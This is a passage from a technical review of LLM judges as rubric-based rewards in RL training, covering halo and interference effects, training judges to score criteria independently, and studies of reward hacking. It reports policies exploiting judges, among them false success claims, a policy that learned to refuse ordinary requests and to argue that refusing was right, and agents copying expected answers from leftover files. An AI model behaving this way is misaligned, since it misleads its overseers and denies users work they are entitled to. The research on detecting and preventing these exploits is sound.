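| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

A large unexplained share is a different problem from reweighting. A judge that always counted style double would have the wrong weights, but the regression would fully explain its verdicts. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) points out that when the explained share is low, no weighting of the criteria reproduces the verdicts. Random noise and weights that change from question to question also add to the unexplained share, so the paper goes too far in attributing it to factors outside the rubric. In the 2025 study, the judge was prompted to consider which weights suited the subject, while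 the regression assumed the same weights throughout.

Style alone tracked the overall score almost perfectly in the 2024 study, while all five criteria together often explained less than half of its variance in the 2025 study. Averaging probably explains the difference. The 2024 correlations compare whole models, and much of the noise in individual verdicts cancels out over 500 questions. When Feuer and colleagues converted the 2025 verdicts into a ranking of models, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. GRPO works with individual attempts, so the noisier figures are the relevant ones for training.

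Neither study gave the judge numerical weights, so neither directly tests whether judges follow them. Both also used older models as judges. Developers can run the same regression on their own judge, but halo makes the result harder to interpret. If two criteria correlate at 0.93, the uncertainty about each one's weight is about 2.7 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, and the regression may not show whether the judge is rewarding honesty or courtesy.

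In the 2025 study, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. At 0.93, five criteria would act like 1.06 independent ones. The researchers conclude that the judges can't tell the criteria apart, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) raises the same concern about fluency and relevance. But the first study didn't remove the true correlation between criteria, and a model that gives more correct answers may well give more complete ones too, so the study's figures are better read as an upper limit on halo.

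Some criteria also produce less stable scores than others. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges on summaries, chat answers and images. They made small changes to the prompt, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. They then fitted a statistical model that separates the quality of each item from the way the judge uses its scale:

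P(Y ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Y is the score, θ is the item's quality, α is how sharply the judge distinguishes good items from bad ones, and βₖ is the quality at which a score of k or more becomes more likely than not. For each version of the prompt, the researchers calculated how much quality varied among items with the same score. They considered a judge consistent if this figure differed by no more than 10% between versions.

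No judge passed on every criterion. When GPT-4o-mini scored news summaries, the variation was 4% for relevance, 6% for coherence, 60% for fluency and 92% for factual consistency. A typo could thus affect scores on some criteria much more than on others, even with the same judge and texts.

Detailed instructions with step-by-step reasoning made some judges more consistent. For example, GPT-4o's variation on the naturalness of chat replies fell from 28% to 1%. But adding step-by-step reasoning to the detailed instructions made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five chat criteria. These results are another reason to check a judge on each criterion separately, although the study doesn't measure halo or interference.

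### Interference between criteria

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures interference directly. The researchers kept an answer and one criterion fixed and changed the rest of the rubric in four ways: going from the criterion alone to the full rubric, expanding a smaller set of criteria, reordering the list, and adding criteria from unrelated conversations.

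With Qwen3-32B as the judge, scoring all the criteria together instead of separately changed 11% of yes-or-no verdicts on medical answers, 28% of 0-to-4 scores on scientific answers, and 30% of 1-to-5 scores on general answers. Random variation can't explain these changes, because the judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time in repeated runs with the same rubric.

The paper emphasises that only 36% of the medical answers kept all their verdicts, which makes the verdicts seem less consistent than they were. With up to ten criteria per answer, 11% of verdicts changing independently would produce about the same figure.

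Interference grew with rubric length. On the scientific answers, the average gap between a criterion's score when judged alone and when judged with others rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Even irrelevant criteria caused interference. When the researchers added criteria from other conversations, Qwen3-32B kept all its scores the same for only 20% of the answers.

Interference between criteria can also push scores apart, whereas a halo effect would pull them in the same direction. In one example, a judge gave an answer a 3 for comprehension and a 3 for factuality when it scored them separately. When it scored comprehension, factuality and readability together, comprehension rose to 4 and factuality fell to 2.

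This weakens one advantage of rubrics, that developers can change one line without affecting the rest. If the shop adds a criterion about response time halfway through training, its judge may start to score honesty differently, and the policy would then get a different reward for the same closing message. Developers could detect such a shift by rescoring a fixed set of trajectories after every edit.

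### A separate call for each criterion

Scoring each criterion in its own call prevents interference between criteria, because each prompt contains only one. If a program adds up the scores, separate scoring also prevents the judge from implicitly reweighting the criteria.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces halo but doesn't remove it. Sunkavalli had six inexpensive judges score 125 essays again this way. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. By the formula above, the effective number of independent errors over five criteria would rise from 2.2 to 3.0. Some halo probably remains because the judge still reads the whole text each time. At the shop, a judge that scores only honesty still sees how polite the agent was.

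Lower halo doesn't necessarily mean more accurate verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three inexpensive judges both ways on 5,003 human-labeled pairs of a text and a criterion. The paper mainly compares these judges with "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. The costs below follow from the paper's cost ratios.

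| Judge | One criterion per call | Whole rubric in one call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about $1.80 | about $1.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about $20.50 | about $11.50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about $4.20 | about $3.40 |

The study's main conclusions were the same whether the language-model judges scored one criterion at a time or read the whole rubric. The accuracy of Jev, one of the decision models, differed significantly from theirs in 8 of 27 comparisons in the first mode and 7 in the second. The judges also repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors (96.0% and 96.8%), compared with the roughly half expected if their errors were independent. Many of the judges' errors therefore don't come from other criteria in the prompt, and separate calls won't fix them. The study didn't measure halo or interference.

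Separate calls less than doubled the cost in this study, but the texts were short. With agents, the trajectory usually makes up most of the input, and each separate call processes it again. If the shop's trajectories average 50,000 tokens, a group of eight attempts takes 400,000 input tokens with one call per attempt and 1.6 million with four. On the investment-banking tasks of Dücker and colleagues, which have about a hundred criteria each, separate calls were so expensive that the researchers stopped the run. Some providers charge less for text that they have recently processed, which would reduce the difference.

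Those banking tests are also the closest evidence on agents. Batch size hardly affected accuracy in them, so narrow factual checks can probably share a call. The shop could score success and side effects together and give honesty and courtesy a call each. The judge would then read each trajectory three times instead of four, and its assessment of courtesy would stay out of the prompt when it scores honesty.

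### Training a judge to score criteria independently

The interference study also offers a way to get some of the benefit of separate calls from a single call. The researchers' method, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), fine-tunes the judge to score each criterion in a long rubric as it would score that criterion alone. It needs no human labels and no stronger model:

1. The judge scores an answer on all the criteria together and writes a short analysis and a verdict for each.
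2. A program splits this text into one segment per criterion.
3. A second copy of the judge, the teacher, goes through the same analysis of each criterion, but with only that criterion in its prompt. At every token, it gives the probabilities of what could come next.
4. Training moves the judge's own probabilities towards the teacher's. For the verdicts and formatting, the teacher has the full rubric in its prompt, which keeps the structure of the output stable.
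5. The teacher's weights slowly follow the judge's, and the process repeats.

The researchers also shuffle the criteria during training and sometimes add irrelevant ones. The table shows how often the joint score matched the separate one before and after training.

| Judge | Medical answers | Scientific answers | General answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% → 83% | 71% → 85% | 61% → 72% |
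| Qwen3-8B | 82% → 87% | 77% → 91% | 72% → 81% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% → 90% | 77% → 90% | 72% → 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89% → 88% | 72% → 88% | 70% → 84% |

Consistency improved in 11 of 12 cases. When Qwen3-14B was trained only on scientific answers, it also became more consistent on the other two sets. Fine-tuning the judge to imitate its separate verdicts produced about the same consistency on the scientific answers but changed its judgments more.

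The training's effect on accuracy is less certain, because the researchers compared the verdicts with GPT-4.1's and not with human labels. On the medical answers, the joint verdicts' agreement with GPT-4.1 rose by 0.4 to 2.9 points for three judges but fell from 77.3% to 73.1% for Qwen3-8B. Before training, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they scored all the criteria together than when they scored them separately, so the separate verdicts may have been a poor target for these two judges.

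SARA also requires access to the judge's weights, and preliminary results showed smaller gains for models that reason at length before they answer. The researchers tested it only on text. In a trajectory, the evidence for one criterion may be thousands of tokens from the evidence for the next, and scoring one criterion can help the judge score another. A judge that checks whether the refund succeeded has to find the payment error, which is also the evidence that the promise was false. If it scores honesty alone, it may never look for the error. The shop can avoid this by writing the check into the honesty criterion, for example by requiring the judge to compare the closing message with the payment system's last reply.

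## How a policy in training exploits the judge

A policy exploits its judge when it earns more reward through faults in the judge or the rubric rather than through better behaviour. Researchers usually call this reward hacking. The policy doesn't have to intend to cheat, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scored well.

A policy can exploit either a judge error or a rubric gap. In a judge error, the rubric has the right criterion but the judge misapplies it. For example, a shop's agent writes that a refund is on its way, and the judge marks success as met although the payment system returned an error. In a rubric gap, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves out something that matters. Suppose the agent admits the failed refund in the ninth paragraph of a long, warm apology. The message is accurate and polite, so it gets full marks for honesty and courtesy,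 but most customers would stop reading before the admission. A better judge would catch the false promise but still give the buried admission full marks.

### Why a small fault grows

When developers evaluate a finished agent, the judge's faults affect a fixed set of attempts. In training, each update changes the attempts that the judge sees next. As an earlier example showed, false promises spread if the judge scores them above honest admissions. To see how fast, suppose every failed refund ends in one or the other. Let x be the share of false promises, and let a and b be the average rewards for a false promise and an admission. The basic policy-gradient update changes the log-odds of a false promise, log(x / (1 − x)), at a rate proportional to

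x(1 − x)(a − b)

If a is larger than b, the exploit spreads slowly at first, because x(1 − x) is about 0.01 when x is 1% and 0.25 when x is 50%. It can therefore stay rare for hundreds of updates and then spread quickly. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes these speeds but not the general pattern.

A judge usually has many faults, and a policy won't find all of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could predict which one a policy would exploit first. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems with judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a stock phrase with no solution. For each kind of worthless answer, the researchers calculated

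exposure = N × p × f

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is how often the starting policy produces this kind of answer, and f is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that the policy produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 1.5.

The untrained model almost never produced such answers (19 times in 174,760), so the researchers planted 14 kinds in its fine-tuning data at different rates. The policy then exploited the judge in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted patterns. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. The policy did not come to exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern by rule, and the policy exploited a different one.

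A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. Policies exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited one with an accuracy of 0.933 in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted two of the planted patterns much more often.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. This fits the earlier point that GRPO gives a false success the largest advantage when few other attempts in its group earn a reward.

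These experiments used crude faults, planted patterns and a very small policy. The runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 steps. But the shop's agent may already make false promises without planting. If it does so in 20% of its failed attempts and the judge accepts 60% of those, 256 failures would produce about 31 rewarded false promises.

### Scale AI's study of judge errors

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) separates judge errors from gaps in the rubric. The study used single answers to medical and scientific questions rather than agent trajectories. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts, each with its own weighted checklist. Their four main runs differed only in the field and the training judge, which was either GPT-4o-mini or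 the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference judge. It graded the same answers with the same rubrics but never supplied the reward. Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the policy on 300 prompts per field and asked how much of what it had just gained was real:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

The sums run over all criteria for all test prompts, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shop's judge newly credits success (weight 3), honesty (2) and courtesy (1), and success is the only one of these that all three panel members reject. The exploitation rate is then 3/6, or 50%.

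| Training judge | Field | Agreement with panel on untrained model's answers | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The training reward kept climbing with the weak judge while the panel's score levelled off. With the strong judge, both rose, although the panel still rejected a sizeable share of the new credits. The 14B and 32B policies showed the same pattern as the 7B model when trained on medical questions with the weak judge.

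The rate is conservative in one way, because a credit counts as correct if even one panel member dissents. But it also includes criteria that the judge credits at one checkpoint and not at another because the policy's answers vary at random. Once real improvement slows, these flips make up a larger share of new credits, so the rate can rise without new exploitation. The widening gap between the judge's and the panel's scores is therefore important supporting evidence.

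Results on HealthBench, the physician-written benchmark, also support the finding. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

### What the judges got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three types. The examples here are from the shop.

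- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion requires a cancellation and a refund, and the judge credits it for the cancellation alone.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The message must tell the customer that the refund failed. It says only that she should check her account next week, and the judge infers the rest.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The money must go back to the customer's card, and the judge accepts store credit because that's also a kind of refund.

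The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors reflect general limits of checking rubrics. That may be right, but both training judges and the model that described the errors are OpenAI models, so other judges could have a different mix.

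Another study of single answers, *OPD Before RL* (2026), found an exploit closer to the shop's false promise. A baseline policy increasingly produced answers containing the claim that they satisfied the rubric, even when the derivation or explanation the user had requested was missing. The judge could give such answers high scores. By step 600, all eight answers in 41.2% of the groups received full rubric credit, so the rubric score could no longer separate answers with the requested content from answers with only the claim in those groups.

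### A signal for when to stop

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each test question.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to these answers with the rubric in the prompt (ℓ₁) and without it (ℓ₀).
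3. Average ℓ₀ − ℓ₁ over all the answers.

The result is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it saw the rubric. In all four runs, the signal closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judges' scores peaked at or near the end of training, so they could not be used to detect when the panel's score began to fall.

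This signal can't detect a rubric gap, because it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the signal kept improving until the end, by which point judges without the rubric rated the answers worse than the untrained model's.

### When the rubric is the problem

To find rubric gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's, with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

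| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

A stronger training judge reduced the loss of quality but didn't prevent it. In the two medicine runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In the two science runs, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

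The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. When a model classified 12,956 rubric items, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or formatting, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion items that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of items about correctness or omission that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation and that they didn't retrain a policy with different weights.

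No people compared the answers, so the result depends on the rubric-free judges. Many judges tend to favour long, complete answers, which makes these judges' preference for the shorter ones more credible. The same policy kept improving on HealthBench, which is evidence against the result. But 76.1% of HealthBench's weight also rewards including content, so it may have much the same gap.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal in medicine. Two judges that compared answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model in about 66% and 94% of cases. The paper disputes that incomplete rubrics are the cause and attributes the reversal to the weighted sum, because changing only the aggregation recovered part of the lost appropriateness.

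Most of the loss remained, however. The paper's experiments also found a rubric gap. Adding an unnecessary, high-risk medical test to an answer didn't lower the reward, because no criterion prohibited it. There were also signs of judge error. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria after training, up from about a quarter before, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that an outside judge failed. Incomplete rubrics, the weighted sum and judge errors probably all contributed to the loss.

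The trained model's reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in a long text. The reversal doesn't occur on every kind of task. Both judges almost always preferred the trained model on writing tasks, but they disagreed completely on scientific questions.

### Planting a known bias

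In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which faults a judge has or when the policy starts to use them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a known bias to the reward. Their test environment, CHERRL, calculates

reward = clean score + α × b

The clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature and to 0 otherwise. The size of the bonus, α, is normally 0.5. The four features were certain words, blessings, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on single answers from two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions.

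The policy exploited the bias in six of eight settings. In those six, the reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The onset of exploitation is the step at which the two scores have clearly separated and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
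| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio measures how a feature was related to real success in the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means good answers were more likely than bad ones to have the feature. Features that rarely accompanied success took much longer to spread. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the task itself makes a feature of good answers more common, so the policy produces it often enough to encounter the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

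When an agent handles refunds for a shop, a sentence such as "your refund is on its way" belongs in nearly every successful attempt, so training would make it more common even if the judge never made a mistake. The agent would then be more likely to write it after a failed refund too, and a lenient judge might reward it.

Exploitation reduced performance on the tasks the policy was trained for. On a separate instruction-following test, the policy scored 33.3 after training without a planted bias and between 23.7 and 27.3 with one. On health questions, it scored 47.4 without a bias, 44.4 with the bonus for certain words and 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. The untrained model scored 42.8, so the policy still improved when trained with the word bonus but got worse with the self-praise bonus. Scores on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark with a model judge, sometimes barely changed, so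 a good score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a policy hasn't exploited its judge.

The planted bonus was large relative to the researchers' threshold for success, which was a clean score above 0.5. Real biases may be smaller and harder for a policy to discover. They are also harder for developers to find, because nobody has a separate record of them.

Researchers can also use CHERRL to test methods for detecting exploitation. An agent that compared early and late answers in the training logs found the onset in all six runs, usually within about 20 steps. Two monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the onset in three runs. Self-praise in a single answer may look harmless, and the problem is apparent only when the self-praise spreads to more answers.

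### Judges that reason before scoring

If judge errors cause exploitation, a judge that reasons before scoring should be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using single answers to a broad mix of user requests. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, some by reasoning first and others by scoring immediately. They then trained policies against each judge and had the reference judge score the policies' answers.

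| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge (α) | Reference score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 0.878 | Low |
| 14B, immediate score, with rubrics | 0.897 | Low |
| 8B, reasons first, not trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 0.860 | Low |
| 4B, reasons first, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 0.859 | High |
| 8B, reasons first, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 0.893 | High |

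Here α is Krippendorff's alpha, not the bonus in CHERRL. A policy trained against the judge with the highest agreement with the reference judge still learned to exploit it, even though that judge also had a rubric for each request. Larger judges that scored immediately only delayed the exploitation. Agreement before training therefore poorly predicted what would happen during training.

Reasoning judges only appeared to solve the problem. One policy trained with such a judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, learned to refuse ordinary requests and to add text that convinced the judge that refusing was right. Liu and colleagues found this in all of the roughly 100 answers they inspected. The policy also deceived the reference judge, even after the researchers rewrote that judge's instructions to describe the trick. It often fooled GPT-4.1 too. On a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 gave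 the policy a score of 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

This weakens every measurement of exploitation that relies on a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, looks for a growing gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family. A constant bias in either judge can't make this gap grow, but if the policy finds a trick that works on both judges, the gap may not grow either. The Scale AI panel has the same weakness in principle, although three models from different companies should be harder to fool together. Sotopia-RL's claim that its agent hadn't exploited the evaluator is also weakened, because it rested partly on scores from other language models.

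The training judges in this study had learned from the reference judge's reasoning, so a policy that exploited them was especially likely to exploit the reference judge too. They had not learned from GPT-4.1's reasoning, which makes its errors more worrying. However, policies that started from two Qwen models did less well on the GPT-4.1 benchmark, so the exploit doesn't transfer equally from every policy.

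### What happens with agents

The experiments so far concern single answers. An early result on agents comes from 2024, when Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, trained Mistral-7B for SOTOPIA's simulated conversations. The model first imitated conversations by GPT-4 and then its own best ones. GPT-4 chose the examples in both stages by their score for goal completion. On the 14 hardest scenarios, GPT-4 and human raters then scored the trained agent and a GPT-4 agent:

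| Agent | GPT-4's goal score | Human goal score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |
| Trained Mistral-7B | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |

GPT-4 scored the trained agent almost as high as itself, but human raters still saw a gap of nearly a full point. The difference between GPT-4's scores and the human scores grew during training, even though the researchers used the judge only to filter examples, which gives a policy less opportunity to exploit it than reinforcement learning does.

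Style may also explain part of the difference, because imitating GPT-4 makes an agent sound like GPT-4, and GPT-4 may rate that style more highly. Although the agent's score was inflated, the training did improve it. Human raters scored the agent about two points higher than the untrained model for believability and relationships.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes more recent agents that review contracts and check legal compliance. A second model repeatedly rewrote the agents' instructions and kept the versions that scored best, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. One of the judge's criteria was whether an agent's explanation matched a human reviewer's. The rewriting model made the agent begin every explanation with phrases that made the judge more likely to pass it. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding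 defects.

In another case, a software bug had labelled a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge marked this as an error. The rewriting model then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which made the agent worse at its job. In an evaluation, the same wrong label would only have lowered the score by one point.

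Some agents copied the expected answers from files that earlier evaluations had left in their workspace. On one test set, an agent passed all 47 cases this way, but only 68.1% of them in a clean environment. The cheating was discovered because one case had a nonsensical expected answer that no honest analysis could produce. A more accurate judge wouldn't have helped, because the answers did match. To catch the cheating, the judge would have needed information about how the agents got their answers.

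Wahi's account is one engineer's field report, based on test sets of 9 to 100 cases and mostly single runs. It gives no figures to support the claim that the agent's ability to find defects stayed the same. Still, it shows that searching for higher scores can reveal a judge's faults even without reinforcement learning.

Agents can also exploit rewards for how they work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes agents that call a search tool because the procedure requires it, then ignore the results and answer from memory. Some research agents are trained with rewards that might encourage this. *DEEPRUBRIC*, for instance, adds a reward for sufficient use of search to its rubric score. It also rewards the quality of the citation behind each claim and gives the rubric the largest weight, so agents should gain less from searches whose results they ignore.

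Hu and colleagues consider keeping a judge reliable during prolonged training an unsolved problem for agents that operate graphical interfaces. They describe SmartSnap, a system that trains agents to take screenshots as evidence of their own success, so that a small judge can check a few images instead of the whole record. This saves a lot of computation, but it also lets the agent choose the evidence. An agent asked to cancel a duplicate order could learn to submit a screenshot of that cancellation and leave out another order it had cancelled by mistake.

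A policy doesn't always exploit its judge, at least over short training runs. The phone agents described earlier, which trained on verdicts from three different judges, ended at or slightly below their best success rates, and the drops were small enough to be due to chance. Those judges were fairly accurate, and the criterion was task success, which usually leaves evidence on the screen.

### Do more criteria make a reward harder to game?

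A long rubric can keep an agent from exploiting the judge only if each criterion is easier to judge than overall quality, the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, and the criteria together cover what matters. Developers often hope for this protection, reasoning that an agent might fool the judge on one criterion but not on twenty at once.

There is decent evidence that narrow criteria are easier to judge. In the study by Liu and colleagues, adding rubrics raised an off-the-shelf judge's agreement with the reference judge from 0.42 to 0.61. For a judge already trained on the task, agreement rose only from 0.88 to 0.90, and the policy still exploited that judge. These figures are averages over ordinary answers, while training pushes the policy towards whichever unusual answers the judge gets wrong. Narrow criteria can also be easier to fake, since an agent needs less skill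 to mention a refund than to make one.

Splitting criteria further would help with about a third of the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found, those in which a criterion had several requirements and the judge accepted it when only some were met. The other two types, unstated content and loose matching, can affect a criterion with only one requirement.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a judge's errors on different criteria are independent. These errors are often correlated, and training rewards a policy for finding behaviour that triggers many errors in its favour at once. One such behaviour is claiming to have satisfied the whole rubric, as in *OPD Before RL*.

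Even if the judge's errors were independent, adding criteria wouldn't provide the protection that developers expect. Suppose an attempt meets none of k equally weighted criteria, and the judge wrongly credits each with probability f. The expected reward is f for any k. Adding criteria reduces only the variance, which is f(1 − f)/k. If f is 0.60 for an agent that claims success and 0.05 for one that admits failure, a judge with one criterion gives the false claim the higher reward 57% of the time, and most of the other comparisons are ties. With 20 criteria, the false claim would get the higher reward almost every time. A longer rubric would therefore reward lying more consistently, which would make it easier for the policy to learn to lie.

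Adding criteria limits the effect of a fault in any one of them. With 20 equally weighted criteria, such a fault can earn at most a twentieth of the reward, although GRPO can magnify that small gain when attempts otherwise score the same. But a longer rubric is also more likely to contain a fault that the policy can exploit. If each criterion independently has a 10% chance of containing one, the chance of at least one is 34% with 4 criteria and 88% with 20.

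The evidence on whether adding criteria helps is mixed. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a broad list of criteria worked better than the essential ones alone. But the rubrics in the Scale AI study were also long, and nine-tenths of their weight rewarded answers for including something. Adding another twenty items of the same kind would have rewarded even longer answers. In a small test on agents, Sotopia-RL found that adding criteria raised the scores GPT-4o gave far more than the scores humans gave, which is consistent with more exploitation but doesn't prove it.

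It's also hard to make criteria both easy to judge and complete. The shop's side-effects criterion, that the agent "changed nothing else", covers every kind of damage to the records, but judges have been poor at spotting side effects. The shop could replace it with twenty narrow checks that a judge would get right far more often, but the agent could then cause damage that none of them covers without losing any reward.

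## Measures against exploitation and what they achieve

Developers can make a reward harder to exploit by changing the judge, the rubric, the aggregation or the evidence the judge gets. Stronger judges and stopping training at the right time help, as the previous section described, but neither fixes gaps in the rubric. Researchers have tested most of the other measures only on single answers. The exceptions are some rubrics that change during a search agent's training, and judges that inspect the agent's environment themselves.

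### Several judges instead of one

In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions, using the same rubrics with each of five judges. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training, so the best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst.

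Combining judges by averaging their ratings didn't help. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 as the pair, the average produced a worse model than DeepSeek alone. The researchers' own method, RaRE, combines the ratings more selectively:

1. Each judge reads the answer and the whole rubric and gives a rating from 1 to 5. The code also reads the probability p(k) that the judge assigned to each possible rating k.
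2. From these probabilities it calculates the judge's expected rating, E = Σ k p(k), and a confidence, c = 1 / (1 + V), where V is the variance of the rating.
3. The reward is the average of the expected ratings, weighted by confidence and divided by 5.
4. If the judges differ by more than a set share of the scale, the code replaces the answer's reward with the mean of the other answers in its group. The answer's advantage is then zero, so it has no effect on training.

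Suppose one judge assigns equal probability to ratings of 2 and 4, and another assigns all its probability to 4. The first has an expected rating of 3 and a confidence of 0.5, and the second has an expected rating of 4 and a confidence of 1. The confidence-weighted average is (0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 1.5 = 3.67. In the medical runs, the code dropped answers on which the judges were more than 1.2 points apart, so it would keep this answer, where they differ by 1 point.

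| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

GPT-4o-mini also scored the benchmark, but RaRE still came first when a judge from another family graded the answers.

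The size of the gain is doubtful. The published error margins cover the choice of test questions, not differences between training runs, and the medical results seem to come from one run each. When the researchers varied the threshold, dropping 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273. Discarding so few answers seems unlikely to do that much harm, so the runs probably vary a lot by chance. The researchers also chose the medical threshold using questions from HealthBench itself. On GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, they trained five models per setting, and RaRE's lead over the best single judge (0.412 against 0.406) was not statistically significant.

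Dropping disagreements can't remove an error that the judges share, and it can raise the error rate when each judge is wrong more often than right. Suppose two judges each independently accept 60% of the shop agent's false promises. They both accept 36% and both reject 16%, and the code drops the other 48%. The judges then accept 36/52, or 69%, of the false promises that are left. If each judge accepted only 30%, that share would fall to 16%. Real judges' errors overlap, so the code would drop fewer cases.

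Liu, Harrington and colleagues also warn that the filter may discard cases in which one judge correctly spots a safety problem that the other misses. For serious faults, it seems better to withhold the reward if either judge objects. The two judges in the example would then let through 36% of false promises instead of 60%, but they would also raise more false alarms. If each judge wrongly objects to 5% of honest messages, nearly 10% of those messages would lose their reward.

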